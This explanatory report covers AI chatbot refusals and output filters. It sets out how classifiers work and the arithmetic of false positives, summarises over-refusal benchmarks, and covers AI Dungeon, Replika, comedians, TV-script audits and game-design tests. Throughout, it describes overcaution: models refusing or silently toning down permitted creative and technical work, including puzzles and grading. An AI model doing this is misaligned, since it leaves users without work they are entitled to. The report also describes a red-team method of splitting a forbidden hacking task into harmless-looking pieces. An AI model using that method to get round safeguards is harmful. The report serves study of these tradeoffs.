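# User Reactions to AI Refusals and Output Filters: False Positives, Bias and Creative Work

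## How chatbot refusals and filters work, and why they catch harmless requests

The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each publish a usage policy, a set of rules on what customers may use the system to produce, and enforce it partly by machine. Often the chatbot itself declines all or part of a request, which is called a refusal. In other cases, a separate mechanism called a filter blocks, erases, reroutes or changes the text on its way in or out. Most filters depend on a classifier, a smaller automated system that labels a prompt or an answer as allowed or not allowed.

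Chatbots and their filters both make mistakes. A false positive, which users often call a false trigger, is a harmless request or answer that a safeguard treats as harmful. Over-refusal is a slightly narrower term for a model's own tendency to refuse harmless requests. People have complained about these errors since 2021. They have also complained that safeguards treat subjects and groups unequally and spoil fiction, comedy and brainstorming. The companies reply that a few users do want help with weapons, malware or abuse, and that letting one of them through can do far more harm than wrongly refusing a novelist. The strength of that argument depends on how the safeguards work and how rare harmful requests are.

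### One request, start to finish

Suppose a system administrator asks a chatbot, "How do I kill a child process without killing its parent?" This is a routine question about how to stop a running program without also stopping the program that started it.

The company puts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that users normally never see, before the administrator's words when it sends them to the model. Some services also rewrite the request. Image generators do this most, expanding a short prompt into a longer description and sometimes adding or dropping details. If the software doesn't tell the user about the change, it is a silent alteration, and the user gets an ordinary-looking result that doesn't quite match the request.

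An input classifier then scores the text for how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category, and the service acts if the score passes a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes a two-stage version for cybersecurity. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic for text that looks related to hacking. The probe uses the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, so the model must already be running. A separate language model then checks only the text the probe flags, which saves compute because this second check takes more of it. The service uses both results to decide whether to block.

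The administrator may see different responses to a flag on different services. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 uses a fallback, in which the software hands the flagged request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The weaker model can easily answer a question about killing a process, but it is less capable at hard security work. Anthropic reports that the classifiers fired consistently across its cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on them. On other services, the user may get no written reply. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models through an API, the programming interface that developers use, and in 2% of cases received only an error code from a safety filter.

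If the request gets past the classifier, the model can still refuse it. Companies train models on examples of requests to decline, and the same network that writes answers also writes the refusals. This makes the model more flexible than a filter, because it can give a reason and the user can add context and try again.

Li and colleagues sorted refusals into four groups by the reason given: no reason, a claimed inability, the company's rules, or the wrongness of the request. Most of the models mainly gave ethical reasons, which place the fault with the person asking. Some refusals are harder to recognise, because a model may reinterpret the request as a more innocent one and answer that without saying so. A model may also announce a refusal and then comply, or agree and then not comply, so the researchers coded each reply by what it contained, not what it announced. Another 4% of replies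 were partial compliance, meaning that the model delivered a recognisable piece of the task and stopped. This report uses the term more narrowly, for an answer in general terms that leaves out the details judged risky, which is roughly what OpenAI aims for with its "safe-completion" training. All 200 prompts were harmful by design, so the study describes the forms refusals take but can't show how often people with harmless requests receive them.

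The output classifier is the last stage, and it checks the answer as the model produces it. Chat services display answers word by word, so the classifier can flag an answer when the user has already read half of it. The service then stops or removes the text and shows a stock notice instead. This can happen even when the question was not flagged. For example, administrators routinely use scripts that find and terminate programs in bulk, but these can look much like the scripts ransomware uses to shut down backup software before it encrypts a victim's files.

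The safeguard that is hardest to notice acts inside the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its documentation disclosed measures to limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at building frontier language models. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the developer Willison (2026) drew attention to the passage. The news report *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* lists the methods, which include changing the prompt and using "steering vectors", numbers added to the network's internal state to push its behaviour in one direction. Anthropic expected the measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Because users see no refusal, complaints will undercount these alterations.

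### Why safeguards catch harmless requests

The simplest cause of mistaken refusals is vocabulary. Classifiers and models learn from labelled examples, and words like "kill", "inject" and "bomb" appear more often in the harmful ones. A system that relies on these words rather than their context will block the administrator's request about killing a child process. The leading models themselves now rarely make this mistake, as the test results below show, and most of their remaining errors involve harder cases.

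Much of the over-blocking comes from missing context. A defender and an attacker can type the same sentence, and the text does not reveal who wrote it. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for security holes in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but blocks the same search in compiled programs because attackers more often work without the source. This also blocks some people who, the company concedes, have innocent reasons for the search. One way to address the problem is to verify users' identities outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announces a model for the general public with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and invites organisations with legitimate work in those fields to apply for Mythos, the same underlying model with access for vetted users.

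Missing context also helps attackers, which pushes companies toward more false positives. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm hired by Anthropic, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working attacks out of Fable 5.1. Requests that stated the goal triggered the safeguards. In ten sessions, the testers made some headway by splitting a forbidden task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, such as a fix and its test, an explanation of a class of bug, or a small utility. Six of those sessions still produced no working attack, and the other four needed a weaker model to complete the attack. That is a good result for Anthropic, but a company that wants to stop harmful projects assembled this way has a reason to be suspicious of harmless-looking requests, even though most people who send them mean no harm.

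Fiction can trigger filters in a similar way. A thriller contains threats, a war novel contains atrocities, and a classifier that scores the text alone may flag a character's intent as the author's. People also use stories to disguise harmful requests. Anthropic's reviewers found the model behind Fable 5.1 slightly more likely than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the tester called it an academic or historical exercise, and they had seen a similar weakness to fictional and role-play framings in Claude Opus 5. The obvious fix is to train the model to give such framings less weight, but it would then refuse more requests from honest novelists.

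A classifier gives each request a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which requests are blocked. A lower cutoff misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, M is the harm from letting a harmful one through, and F is the harm from blocking a harmless one, then the average harm is pM from allowing the request and (1 − p)F from blocking it. Blocking does less harm whenever p is greater than F/(F + M). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1%, and by this rule the company should block a request even when it is almost 99% likely to be innocent. The formula is only as good as the estimate of M. Nobody can measure M for something like a biological weapon, and a company that sets it high enough can justify blocking nearly any request on the subject.

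Anthropic is fairly open about making this choice. It gave Fable 5.1 what it calls a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking than earlier ones. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described a "temporarily wider" margin while the company works on its false positives. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defends the priority from a customer's point of view. The writer accepts that the vast majority of requests are not malicious, but argues that users are better off falling back to the weaker model 5% of the time than having it 100% of the time, which the writer takes to be the practical alternative. This is a decent argument for people with mixed work, but it offers little to someone whose whole job involves the kind of requests that get flagged.

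Classifiers block some harmless requests by design. Anthropic intends its classifier to block a good deal of dual-use work, meaning work with knowledge that serves both beneficial and harmful ends, and it reserves "false positive" for uses the classifier is not intended to block. A toxicologist with an innocent question gets the same notice whether the classifier made an error or applied the policy correctly. This report counts both as false positives because the request was harmless either way. Better engineering reduces the errors, but only a change of policy helps with the intended blocks.

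In August 2026, Anthropic changed which biology content it blocks for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, staff revised the written rules that define forbidden and allowed content, added detailed exceptions for benign uses, asked a range of experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that biology blocks fell by about 85%, while dual-use work such as virology and toxicology stayed off limits. Any false positive rate therefore depends on where the company sets the boundary between forbidden and allowed content, which it can change.

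### A worked example

Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier is wrong most of the times it flags a request. In an invented example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful. A classifier catches 950 of them, but it also flags 2% of the 999,000 harmless conversations, or 19,980.

Of the 20,930 conversations the system flags, 950 are harmful and 19,980 are harmless. About 95% of the flags are therefore false, even though the system catches 95% of harmful conversations and leaves 98% of harmless ones alone. If it caught all 1,000 harmful conversations, the false share would still be about 95%. The error rate on harmless conversations matters far more. To make even half of the flags correct, the company would have to cut that rate from 2% to just under 0.1%.

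People often run three different quantities together here:

- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags, 2%.
- The **share of flags that are false** is 95%. Someone staring at a warning message cares about this one.
- The **share of sessions affected** is the portion of all conversations that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. It is 20,930 in a million, or 2.1%.

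A company and a critic can both be right about the same filter when the company reports that it flags about 2% of conversations and the critic reports that 95% of those flags are wrong. The filter raises 21 false alarms for each harmful conversation it stops, but it is still better than no filter if missing a harmful conversation does more than 21 times as much harm as a false alarm. That seems easy to argue for requests for help with a nerve agent, but not for requests for a rude joke.

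A low rate of false flags per message can still mean a much higher rate per session, especially for people who give the model long tasks. If a classifier checks every message and wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and the errors are independent, a session of 50 harmless messages has about a 5% chance of being interrupted at least once.

The errors aren't spread evenly, although the discussion above assumes they are. Suppose all 19,980 false flags fall on one occupation, perhaps security testers, whose members hold 5% of the harmless conversations, or 49,950. The filter would then flag 40% of their harmless conversations (19,980 / 49,950) and none of anyone else's, but every figure in the list above would stay the same.

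Real errors cluster by subject, though not neatly. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 on a broad index, the model fell back on about 8% of the tasks, most of them science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

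Researchers usually measure false refusals by collecting harmless prompts that look dangerous and counting how many a model refuses. *XSTest*, by Röttger and colleagues (2023), established this approach with 250 safe prompts, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, so that a model can't score well by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. *OR-Bench*, by Cui and colleagues (2024), used language models to generate about 80,000 prompts. *FalseReject*, by Zhang and colleagues (2025), pairs 16,000 prompts in 44 categories with worked-out responses, so that developers can use them for training as well as testing.

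AI companies now run tests of this kind before a release. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of benign requests and Claude Opus 4 refused 0.05%. The September 2026 test behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 figures used benign prompts on sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It covered each model both through the API, without a system prompt, and on the consumer site claude.ai, with one.

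| Model | Benign prompts refused, API | Benign prompts refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Later models had similar results where Anthropic has summarised them. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, refused one of 300 legitimate election questions (0.33%) in single-turn tests. Claude Opus 5.5 refused none of the benign prompts in a set about nutrition, body image and eating disorders.

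The table's two columns show a tradeoff between blocking harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Adding the claude.ai system prompt raised Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%, but it also raised refusals of benign requests from zero to 0.34%. Anthropic found a similar tradeoff in coding tests, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Opus 5.5 gave the most help with legitimate security tasks of any model in its comparison, but it refused the fewest malicious ones.

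For a given model, a stricter refusal threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. A better model can refuse more harmful requests while also helping with more harmless ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests, up from 66.6% for the older Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of permitted security requests, up from 88.7%.

These low rates seem at odds with years of angry posts, partly because the tests leave out the filters. Anthropic ran the comparison in the table without the additional safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time probes, so the 0.34% covers only the model's own refusals and excludes any blocks or fallbacks that a classifier would add. Anthropic reports separately that Fable 5.1's filters block significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5's did, though still more than those on Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

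Measured refusal rates depend just as much on the choice of prompts. *Claude Opus 4.5*, another LessWrong commentary, reports Anthropic's finding that the model refused 0.23% of benign prompts, mainly ones about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. On *RefusalBench*, a public leaderboard from outside the company, the same model refuses 33% of the prompts labelled benign, compared with 4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3% for xAI's Grok 4.20. The more than hundredfold gap between Claude's two rates mostly reflects large differences between the two sets of questions, and perhaps disagreement between their makers about what counts as benign. Neither rate shows how often an ordinary user is refused. The comparison between companies is more informative because the models face the same questions, and on those Claude looks far stricter than its rivals.

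Anthropic counts an over-refusal when the model declines to engage, so its scoring can also miss failures such as vague or watered-down answers. In a separate test of misleading behaviour, Claude Sonnet 5.5 dodged questions on sensitive political and social topics, or answered them too cautiously, slightly more often than most of Anthropic's recent models.

Even a low refusal rate can produce many refusals. A service that receives ten million benign but sensitive requests a day and refuses 0.34% of them turns away 34,000. Only the people refused have something to post about, so a stream of complaints is weak evidence about the overall rate. It is better evidence about where the errors fall. If the same profession or kind of story keeps appearing in the complaints, an average over 16 policy areas does little to rebut them.

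## AI Dungeon, 2021: a filter on private stories

The first large revolt of writers against an AI filter began among players of AI Dungeon in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Dungeon is an online text adventure with no fixed plot or ending. The player types an action or a line of dialogue, and a language model writes what happens next. Nick Walton built the first version at a hackathon and co-founded Latitude, a Utah company, to run it. According to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*, 100,000 people played in the first week and more than a million within six weeks.

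Many players used AI Dungeon more as a writing tool than as a game. They could delete a suggestion they disliked and steer the story elsewhere, and their stories stayed private unless they shared them. One player, known as Mimi, claims in Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) to have written over a million words this way, including poetry, *Twilight Zone* parodies and erotica.

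Latitude ran AI Dungeon on OpenAI's language models. The game launched in December 2019 on an earlier model that OpenAI had released openly, then moved in July 2020 to the much stronger GPT-3, which OpenAI sold as a commercial service. OpenAI made most GPT-3 customers use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it exempted Latitude. For nine months, AI Dungeon gave the public nearly unfiltered access to one of the best language models of the time.

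Players found almost immediately that the game wrote fluently about sex. The model also produced sexual content unprompted, for example when players tried to travel by mounting a dragon, and from the early months it sometimes included children in sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional "safe mode". In February 2021 Walton told Utah Business that the company would rather help users avoid content they didn't want than clamp down on it.

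### Why Latitude added the filter

OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of how the problem was discovered. OpenAI told Wired that in April 2021 a new monitoring system revealed players typing words that led the game to write about sexual encounters involving children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one," said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters*, an apology written after the dispute, dates the discovery to early 2021. Latitude says it learned that players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children, and approached OpenAI about them. Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI describes what players typed and Latitude describes what they published.

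By Latitude's account, OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit such material. Latitude agreed with the change but had to either build its own filter quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and the fantasy violence that adventure games rely on. OpenAI was Latitude's only supplier of language models, and Latitude describes the risk of a shutdown as real. The company, which had about 20 employees, rushed to build its own filter.

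This is a strong case for having some filter, and the players who spoke to reporters mostly accepted it. Latitude's written rule was also fairly narrow. It banned sexual or suggestive content about minors, including fantasy characters who appear to be minors, and the company promised to keep allowing consensual adult content, violence and profanity. In a statement quoted by Screen Rant (2021), Latitude said it still stood for "freedom of thought and expression", but the way it enforced the rule enraged players.

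### The filter's mistakes

Latitude switched the filter on as a test on 26 April 2021. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) describes it as a blocklist, a list of forbidden terms that the software checked against both what players typed and what the model wrote. When the software found a match, the story stopped and the player saw the message "The AI doesn't know what to say".

The filter's most famous error was flagging a sentence about an "8-year-old laptop", which TechSpot's *Machine learning text adventure AI Dungeon now censored* gives as something like "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop". If that wording is right, the mistake is easy to understand, because the sentence contains a child's age and "turn on", which can have a sexual meaning. Another player posted an example in which the filter flagged a question about a "stupid green-jacket-wearing British boy", which is harder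 to explain.

Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports that the filter flagged a player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle as soon as the word "fuck" appeared. In another of the player's stories, it blocked a mother from hugging her children goodbye before work. Walton said these flags were errors. The filter also missed stories it should have caught, according to screenshots other players posted.

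Neither the news reports nor Latitude's apology gives an error rate, and one can't be calculated from players' screenshots. But Latitude later conceded that even players who understood OpenAI's policy had difficulty creating stories "because of all the false positives". This is better evidence than the screenshots that the errors were common, because Latitude ran the filter.

The filter's first version also banned accounts automatically, and Latitude admits that it banned some players by mistake. Others lost their accounts over text they hadn't written. Latitude had fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on material chosen for the game, and players found unsafe content in that material. The company removed it and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model contained unsafe data too. The game could therefore produce a forbidden scene unprompted.

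### Who could read the stories

Many players were more upset to learn that Latitude's staff could open their private stories than they were about blocked sentences. The company said it reviewed flagged content to improve the filter, enforce its policies and comply with the law. It later explained on the chat service Discord that a moderator would stop reading if a flag looked wrong, but might read the user's other stories if it looked right. Walton told Vice that this happened in "very few cases".

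People have to review the flags to find out which are wrong and to reverse the software's mistaken bans. But an inaccurate filter sends more innocent stories to reviewers, so every false positive was also a possible loss of privacy.

A security researcher found a flaw that exposed every story in the game, downloaded several hundred thousand stories from four days in April, and analysed a sample of 188,000. About 31% contained words that suggested explicit sex. This crude keyword count doesn't show how many of the stories involved children, but it suggests that human review threatened the privacy of a large share of players, most of whom may have broken no rule.

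Some of this writing was not pornography in the ordinary sense. One player told Vice about using the game to work through an experience of child sexual assault, because players can pause or edit a scene at will. Even an accurate filter might flag such a story, since its subject is so close to the banned one. The same player compared learning about human review to finding "a hidden camera in the bedroom". Mimi and others accepted policing of public stories but thought private writing should be treated differently.

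Players soon learned that people outside Latitude had also been reading their stories. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* says the company learned on 27 May 2021 that about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories had been posted on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The leak came from a contractor who was labelling text for OpenAI's effort to detect sexual content involving children. Latitude says OpenAI had shared the stories without its knowledge or permission. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player, but it never became public. Latitude delayed telling its users, partly on legal advice and partly because OpenAI had to approve its announcements.

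### No warning

Latitude had not announced the test. On 26 April, players saw an unexplained error message and guessed at the cause until the company published a blog post the next day. In the post, Latitude conceded that even its community moderators had been "caught off guard". Three weeks later, Utah Business found that the company had said nothing more to address the community's concerns.

The company's silence made the rule itself look less trustworthy. One player wrote on Discord that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but it was hard to invest in a product whose restrictions could expand arbitrarily. The worry was reasonable, since the company's chief executive had described a much more permissive approach two months earlier. Advance notice would have let people save their work, ask about human review, or leave before anyone read their stories, though it would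 not have fixed the laptop error.

### Where the players and the company went

The game's rating on Google Play fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6 in about three weeks, though players were deliberately driving it down. Within days, a rival called NovelAI appeared, built on an open model outside OpenAI's control. It advertised encrypted stories and let people import their old ones. More than 6,000 people joined its Discord server before it had a test version. CoreWeave, which supplied NovelAI's computing power, later said the service had grown to 40,000 registered users and over 10,000 active subscribers. AI Dungeon had more than 20,000 players a day in 2021, according to OpenAI's website. These figures don't show how many of NovelAI's customers had left AI Dungeon and how many were new or used both.

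In August 2021, Latitude ended its manual moderation and agreed with OpenAI to send requests that triggered OpenAI's filter to Latitude's own models instead. Players got slower responses but could continue their stories.

Latitude also switched suppliers, from OpenAI to AI21 Labs. AI21's *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) says that OpenAI's restrictions on violence ruled out basic elements of the game such as swords and fights. It is a sales pitch for AI21, and it gives nearly as much attention to money. Latitude ultimately used a model about a tenth the size of AI21's largest because it was cheaper and faster. Content rules were probably one of several reasons for the move. In February 2024, Latitude again offered an OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, as one option among many, according to its *AI Models and Change Log*.

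The content ban that started the dispute is still in force, but almost everything else about its enforcement has changed. Latitude's *What triggers the AI filter?* lists content that suggests, promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children as the only intended trigger. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* explains that the software now generates several possible continuations and shows the player one that passes the filter. If none passes, the player gets a message explaining what happened and suggesting ways to continue. No human reviews these cases, and nothing a player does in private, single-player stories can lead to a ban. Latitude has therefore given up the power to punish private misuse, but a false positive now usually does no more than change the next paragraph a player sees.

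### Replika, 2023: a deliberate restriction

One of the players who spoke to Vice had come to AI Dungeon from Replika, a chatbot app that people use as a friend or romantic partner. Replika's users also revolted, in February 2023, but in that case the software was working as its maker intended.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that on 3 February Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and, without alerting users, removed erotic role-play everywhere, a feature it had sold to subscribers. Companions that used to join in now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March the company let anyone who had signed up before 1 February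 return to the old version.

A better classifier would have helped the mother and the ballerina in AI Dungeon, but not Replika's adult subscribers, because the company had withdrawn the feature from everyone. The regulator had complained about children's access, so the alternative was to reliably separate adults from minors. OpenAI later faced the same problem with adult content on ChatGPT.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the reaction in 12,793 posts that 3,784 people made on Reddit forums about Replika in January and February 2023. They used software to label each post's sentiment and searched for terms related to mental health and refunds.

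| Reddit posts about Replika | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Share with mental health terms | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| Share mentioning "refund" | 0.10% | 3.30% |

The negative share of daily posts rose by 11 percentage points after the change. It fell by one point around the same date in 2022 and by four after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general explain the rise. The mental health result is much less reliable, because it rests on an increase from 4 posts to 63 and the labels were noisy. When the researchers read 100 posts that the software had classed as sad, only 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 tied it to the total loss of the user's Replika. The posts are good evidence that some people were badly hurt, but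 not of what share of Replika's roughly 2.5 million active users felt that way.

Two surveys help explain why users felt so strongly. In the first, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit rated their relationship with Replika as closer than one with a close friend, but less close than one with a close family member. In the second, 120 users imagined losing various things and rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn each one. The average was 75 for a pet, 64 for Replika and 47 for a favourite brand. Both samples came from fan communities, where the most attached users are likely to gather.

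The Reddit data alone could not establish cause, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update that either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and rejecting. Half of each group read that they could go back to the old version. Among those who imagined a cold companion, average mourning was 51 without that option and 39 with it. Among those who imagined an unchanged companion, it was 8 without the option and 16 with it, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change.

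De Freitas and colleagues attribute the mourning to "identity discontinuity", the sense that the original companion has gone. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, suggests that people judge whether a companion is still the same by weighing cues such as voice, habits and shared history, but acknowledges that no experiment has tested the whole mechanism. The scenario was imaginary and involved general coldness, not a block on sexual content. Still, it suggests that Replika's decision to restore the old version would have reduced the distress without removing it. The restoration also came seven weeks late.

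## Comedians, television scripts and game design: what filters do to creative work

Comedians write for paying audiences, whereas most of AI Dungeon's players wrote for their own amusement. Many comedians rely on material about sex, insults and misery, which chatbots are trained to be careful about. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) had 20 professional comedians write with chatbots and then discuss how it went.

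### Twenty comedians

All 20 comedians performed live and already used AI in their work. Ten came to a workshop at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023, and the other ten joined one of three online sessions. Each session lasted three hours, and each comedian received £300. The comedians wrote alone with a chatbot for about 45 minutes, filled in questionnaires, and then talked as a group for an hour. The Edinburgh group used GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. The online participants used the chatbot they preferred, either GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Google's Bard.

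Some of the comedians objected to how early the moderation came. One said that writers work through weak or offensive versions and then fix them, but AI models start fixing "before you have a chance to explore". Another said that writers moderate themselves anyway, since they won't use what they don't like. This seems right for a first draft, which nobody else reads. But an AI company can't tell a comedian who will throw the draft away from someone who will send it to the person it insults.

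Several comedians also had trouble getting their usual kinds of comedy from the chatbots, including sexually suggestive material, dark humour and offensive jokes. One had to find substitutes for "white supremacy" and "terrorist". Another, whose act has dark parts, said the chatbot "sort of thought I was going to commit suicide" and then "just stopped giving me anything".

The suicide case is the hardest of these to blame on bad design. Missing a suicidal user is so much worse than annoying a comedian that a company should act on fairly weak evidence, for the same reason that the cutoff in the first section was 1%. But the chatbot could have acted without ending the session. It could have asked whether the comedian was all right and, after a sensible answer, gone back to the jokes.

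One comedian wanted performers to keep "the opportunity to set the filters". Mirowski and colleagues broadly agree, and suggest that communities of artists adapt models to their own norms. They concede that letting a small group do this carries risks, but assume that comedians share an interest in not harming, or losing, their audience. That may be true of comedians, but anyone could claim to be one to use filter controls on a public website. The proposal therefore looks much safer for swearing and sex jokes than for material about real, named people.

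The study records complaints but doesn't count how many prompts the chatbots refused. The researchers expected complaints about censorship before they began, and they asked about moderation in the group discussions. They also recruited people who were already open to AI, who were probably kinder to the chatbots than comedians in general would be. All four researchers worked at Google DeepMind, part of the company that made Bard, and they told the comedians this.

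### A hundred television shows

Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) began *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* by asking ChatGPT to write television scripts from plot summaries, and found that it often refused. In one case, ChatGPT responded to a summary of a *Game of Thrones* episode with a red warning and no script, according to Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity*.

To test this at scale, the researchers took 100 shows from a 2019 list of the most watched on IMDb. They collected 3,309 summaries of 1,392 first-season episodes, with up to three per episode. GPT-3.5 wrote two scripts from each summary, and GPT-4 wrote one. They then ran the scripts through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that developers can use directly. It scores text in 11 categories, including violence, harassment and self-harm, and flags the text if any score passes its category's threshold.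 Its results varied from run to run, so the researchers ran each generated script 20 times. They also found real scripts for 81 of the shows and ran each script 60 times.

| Scripts | Number | Scripts flagged | Episodes with at least one flagged script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 81 | 69.1% | n/a |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 6,618 | 18.6% | 46.6% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 3,309 | 17.2% | 35.4% |

GPT-3.5's figure for episodes is higher partly because it made two attempts at each summary. Of the 100 shows, 96 had at least one flagged script written by GPT-3.5, and 90 had at least one written by GPT-4.

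Violence was the main reason for the flags, even after the researchers adjusted for the different thresholds. *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow* had the highest rates, with more than 45% of their generated scripts flagged. Animated shows such as *South Park*, *The Simpsons* and *Rick and Morty*, whose characters constantly insult each other, were also flagged often, for harassment. Comedy had one of the lowest flag rates of any genre, so the classifier flagged sitcoms less often than the comedians' experience might suggest.

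The age ratings make the result look worse for OpenAI, which let people use ChatGPT from the age of 13. The classifier flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG, which American broadcasters consider unsuitable only for younger children, and 71% of those rated TV-14.

The audit by Mahomed and colleagues doesn't quite support their conclusion that ChatGPT would block much of mainstream television. When the classifier flagged a text in late 2023, ChatGPT either left it readable with an orange warning or hid it behind a red notice. The developer version returns only the flag, so the audit could not measure how often a user would have lost the text. The classifier is also not wrong to label a fight scene as violent, so only a change of policy would let the scene through.

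Real scripts averaged 11,728 words. The researchers tried several prompts to get longer scripts from GPT-3.5, and the best prompt produced an average of 576. Real scripts therefore had about twenty times as much room for violence, so the gap between 69% and 18% doesn't show that AI scripts are tamer.

The long summaries, which describe an episode scene by scene, provide better evidence of toning down. The classifier flagged prompts containing these summaries more often than it flagged the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them, so some of the offending material had been lost. GPT-4 sometimes refused openly, but more often, it seems, the user got a script without that material and wasn't told that anything was missing. However, the researchers didn't check how faithfully the scripts followed the plots, and a script of a few hundred words can't include every scene of an hour-long episode, so some of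 the material may have been left out for lack of space.

OpenAI replaced that version of the classifier within weeks of the audit, and the researchers' first tests of the new version showed major changes. The audit's percentages therefore describe the classifier as it was in late 2023.

### Puzzles and a hospital map

A newer test covers interactive stories, in which the audience's choices change what happens. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026) gave current models 20 kinds of design work, such as dialogue trees, puzzles, maps and rule systems. They developed most of the tasks with professional narrative designers. Some prompts triggered safety filters, though the researchers considered those prompts harmless.

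Anthropic's safeguards nevertheless blocked four of the prompts sent to Claude Fable 5 as "violative cyber content", each time over several attempts. One prompt asked for a plot to fit an existing outline, one for a set of rules, and two for puzzles. Game puzzles often involve cracking a code or getting into a locked computer, so hacking terms may have triggered the classifier. The four prompts were under a tenth of the text tasks, but the two for puzzles were half of the puzzle prompts. OpenAI's image generator, GPT image 2, refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital, a fairly common premise for a horror game.

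Koenitz and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to grade the answers, and it twice refused to grade a puzzle written by Google's Gemini.

Some of the refusals went away when the researchers tried again. Others went away only after the researchers added that the content was fictitious, which both designers and attackers can do in a few seconds.

Some models refused requests for fiction, apparently because they took them as questions of fact. When asked about a player character's childhood fear of bananas, one replied that it knew of no such game and didn't "want to invent details". The researchers fixed this by telling the models to act as narrative designers. A frustrated user could easily blame the filter for a refusal like this, even though it had nothing to do with harm.

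Fable 5 still came second among the language models, scoring 11.72 out of 15 against 12.04 for Claude Opus 5. The judge was another Anthropic model, but the researchers removed signs of where each answer came from. For a game designer, the blocks look like an occasional nuisance. Biologists and security testers had much more trouble with the same model, as a later section describes.

### Jokes about whom?

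Some of the comedians' complaints were about who the jokes portrayed. One wrote a comic monologue about Asian women and got a reply about "fostering a respectful and inclusive environment". Another said the chatbot was uncomfortable with a monologue about an Asian woman but wrote one from a white man's perspective when asked. A third complained that it was "taking out the gay language" from material for a show about who decides what is politically correct.

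The comparison between the Asian woman and the white man is almost an experiment, because little in the request changed except the identity. But it comes from one comedian's experience with a 2023 chatbot, and chatbots can answer the same prompt differently each time.

The pattern is older than ChatGPT. OpenAI's first filter for GPT-3 sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe. *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) mentions a wholly positive statement that the filter marked unsafe, apparently because it contained the word "lesbian". In the filter's training examples, the names of minority groups may have appeared mostly in abusive text.

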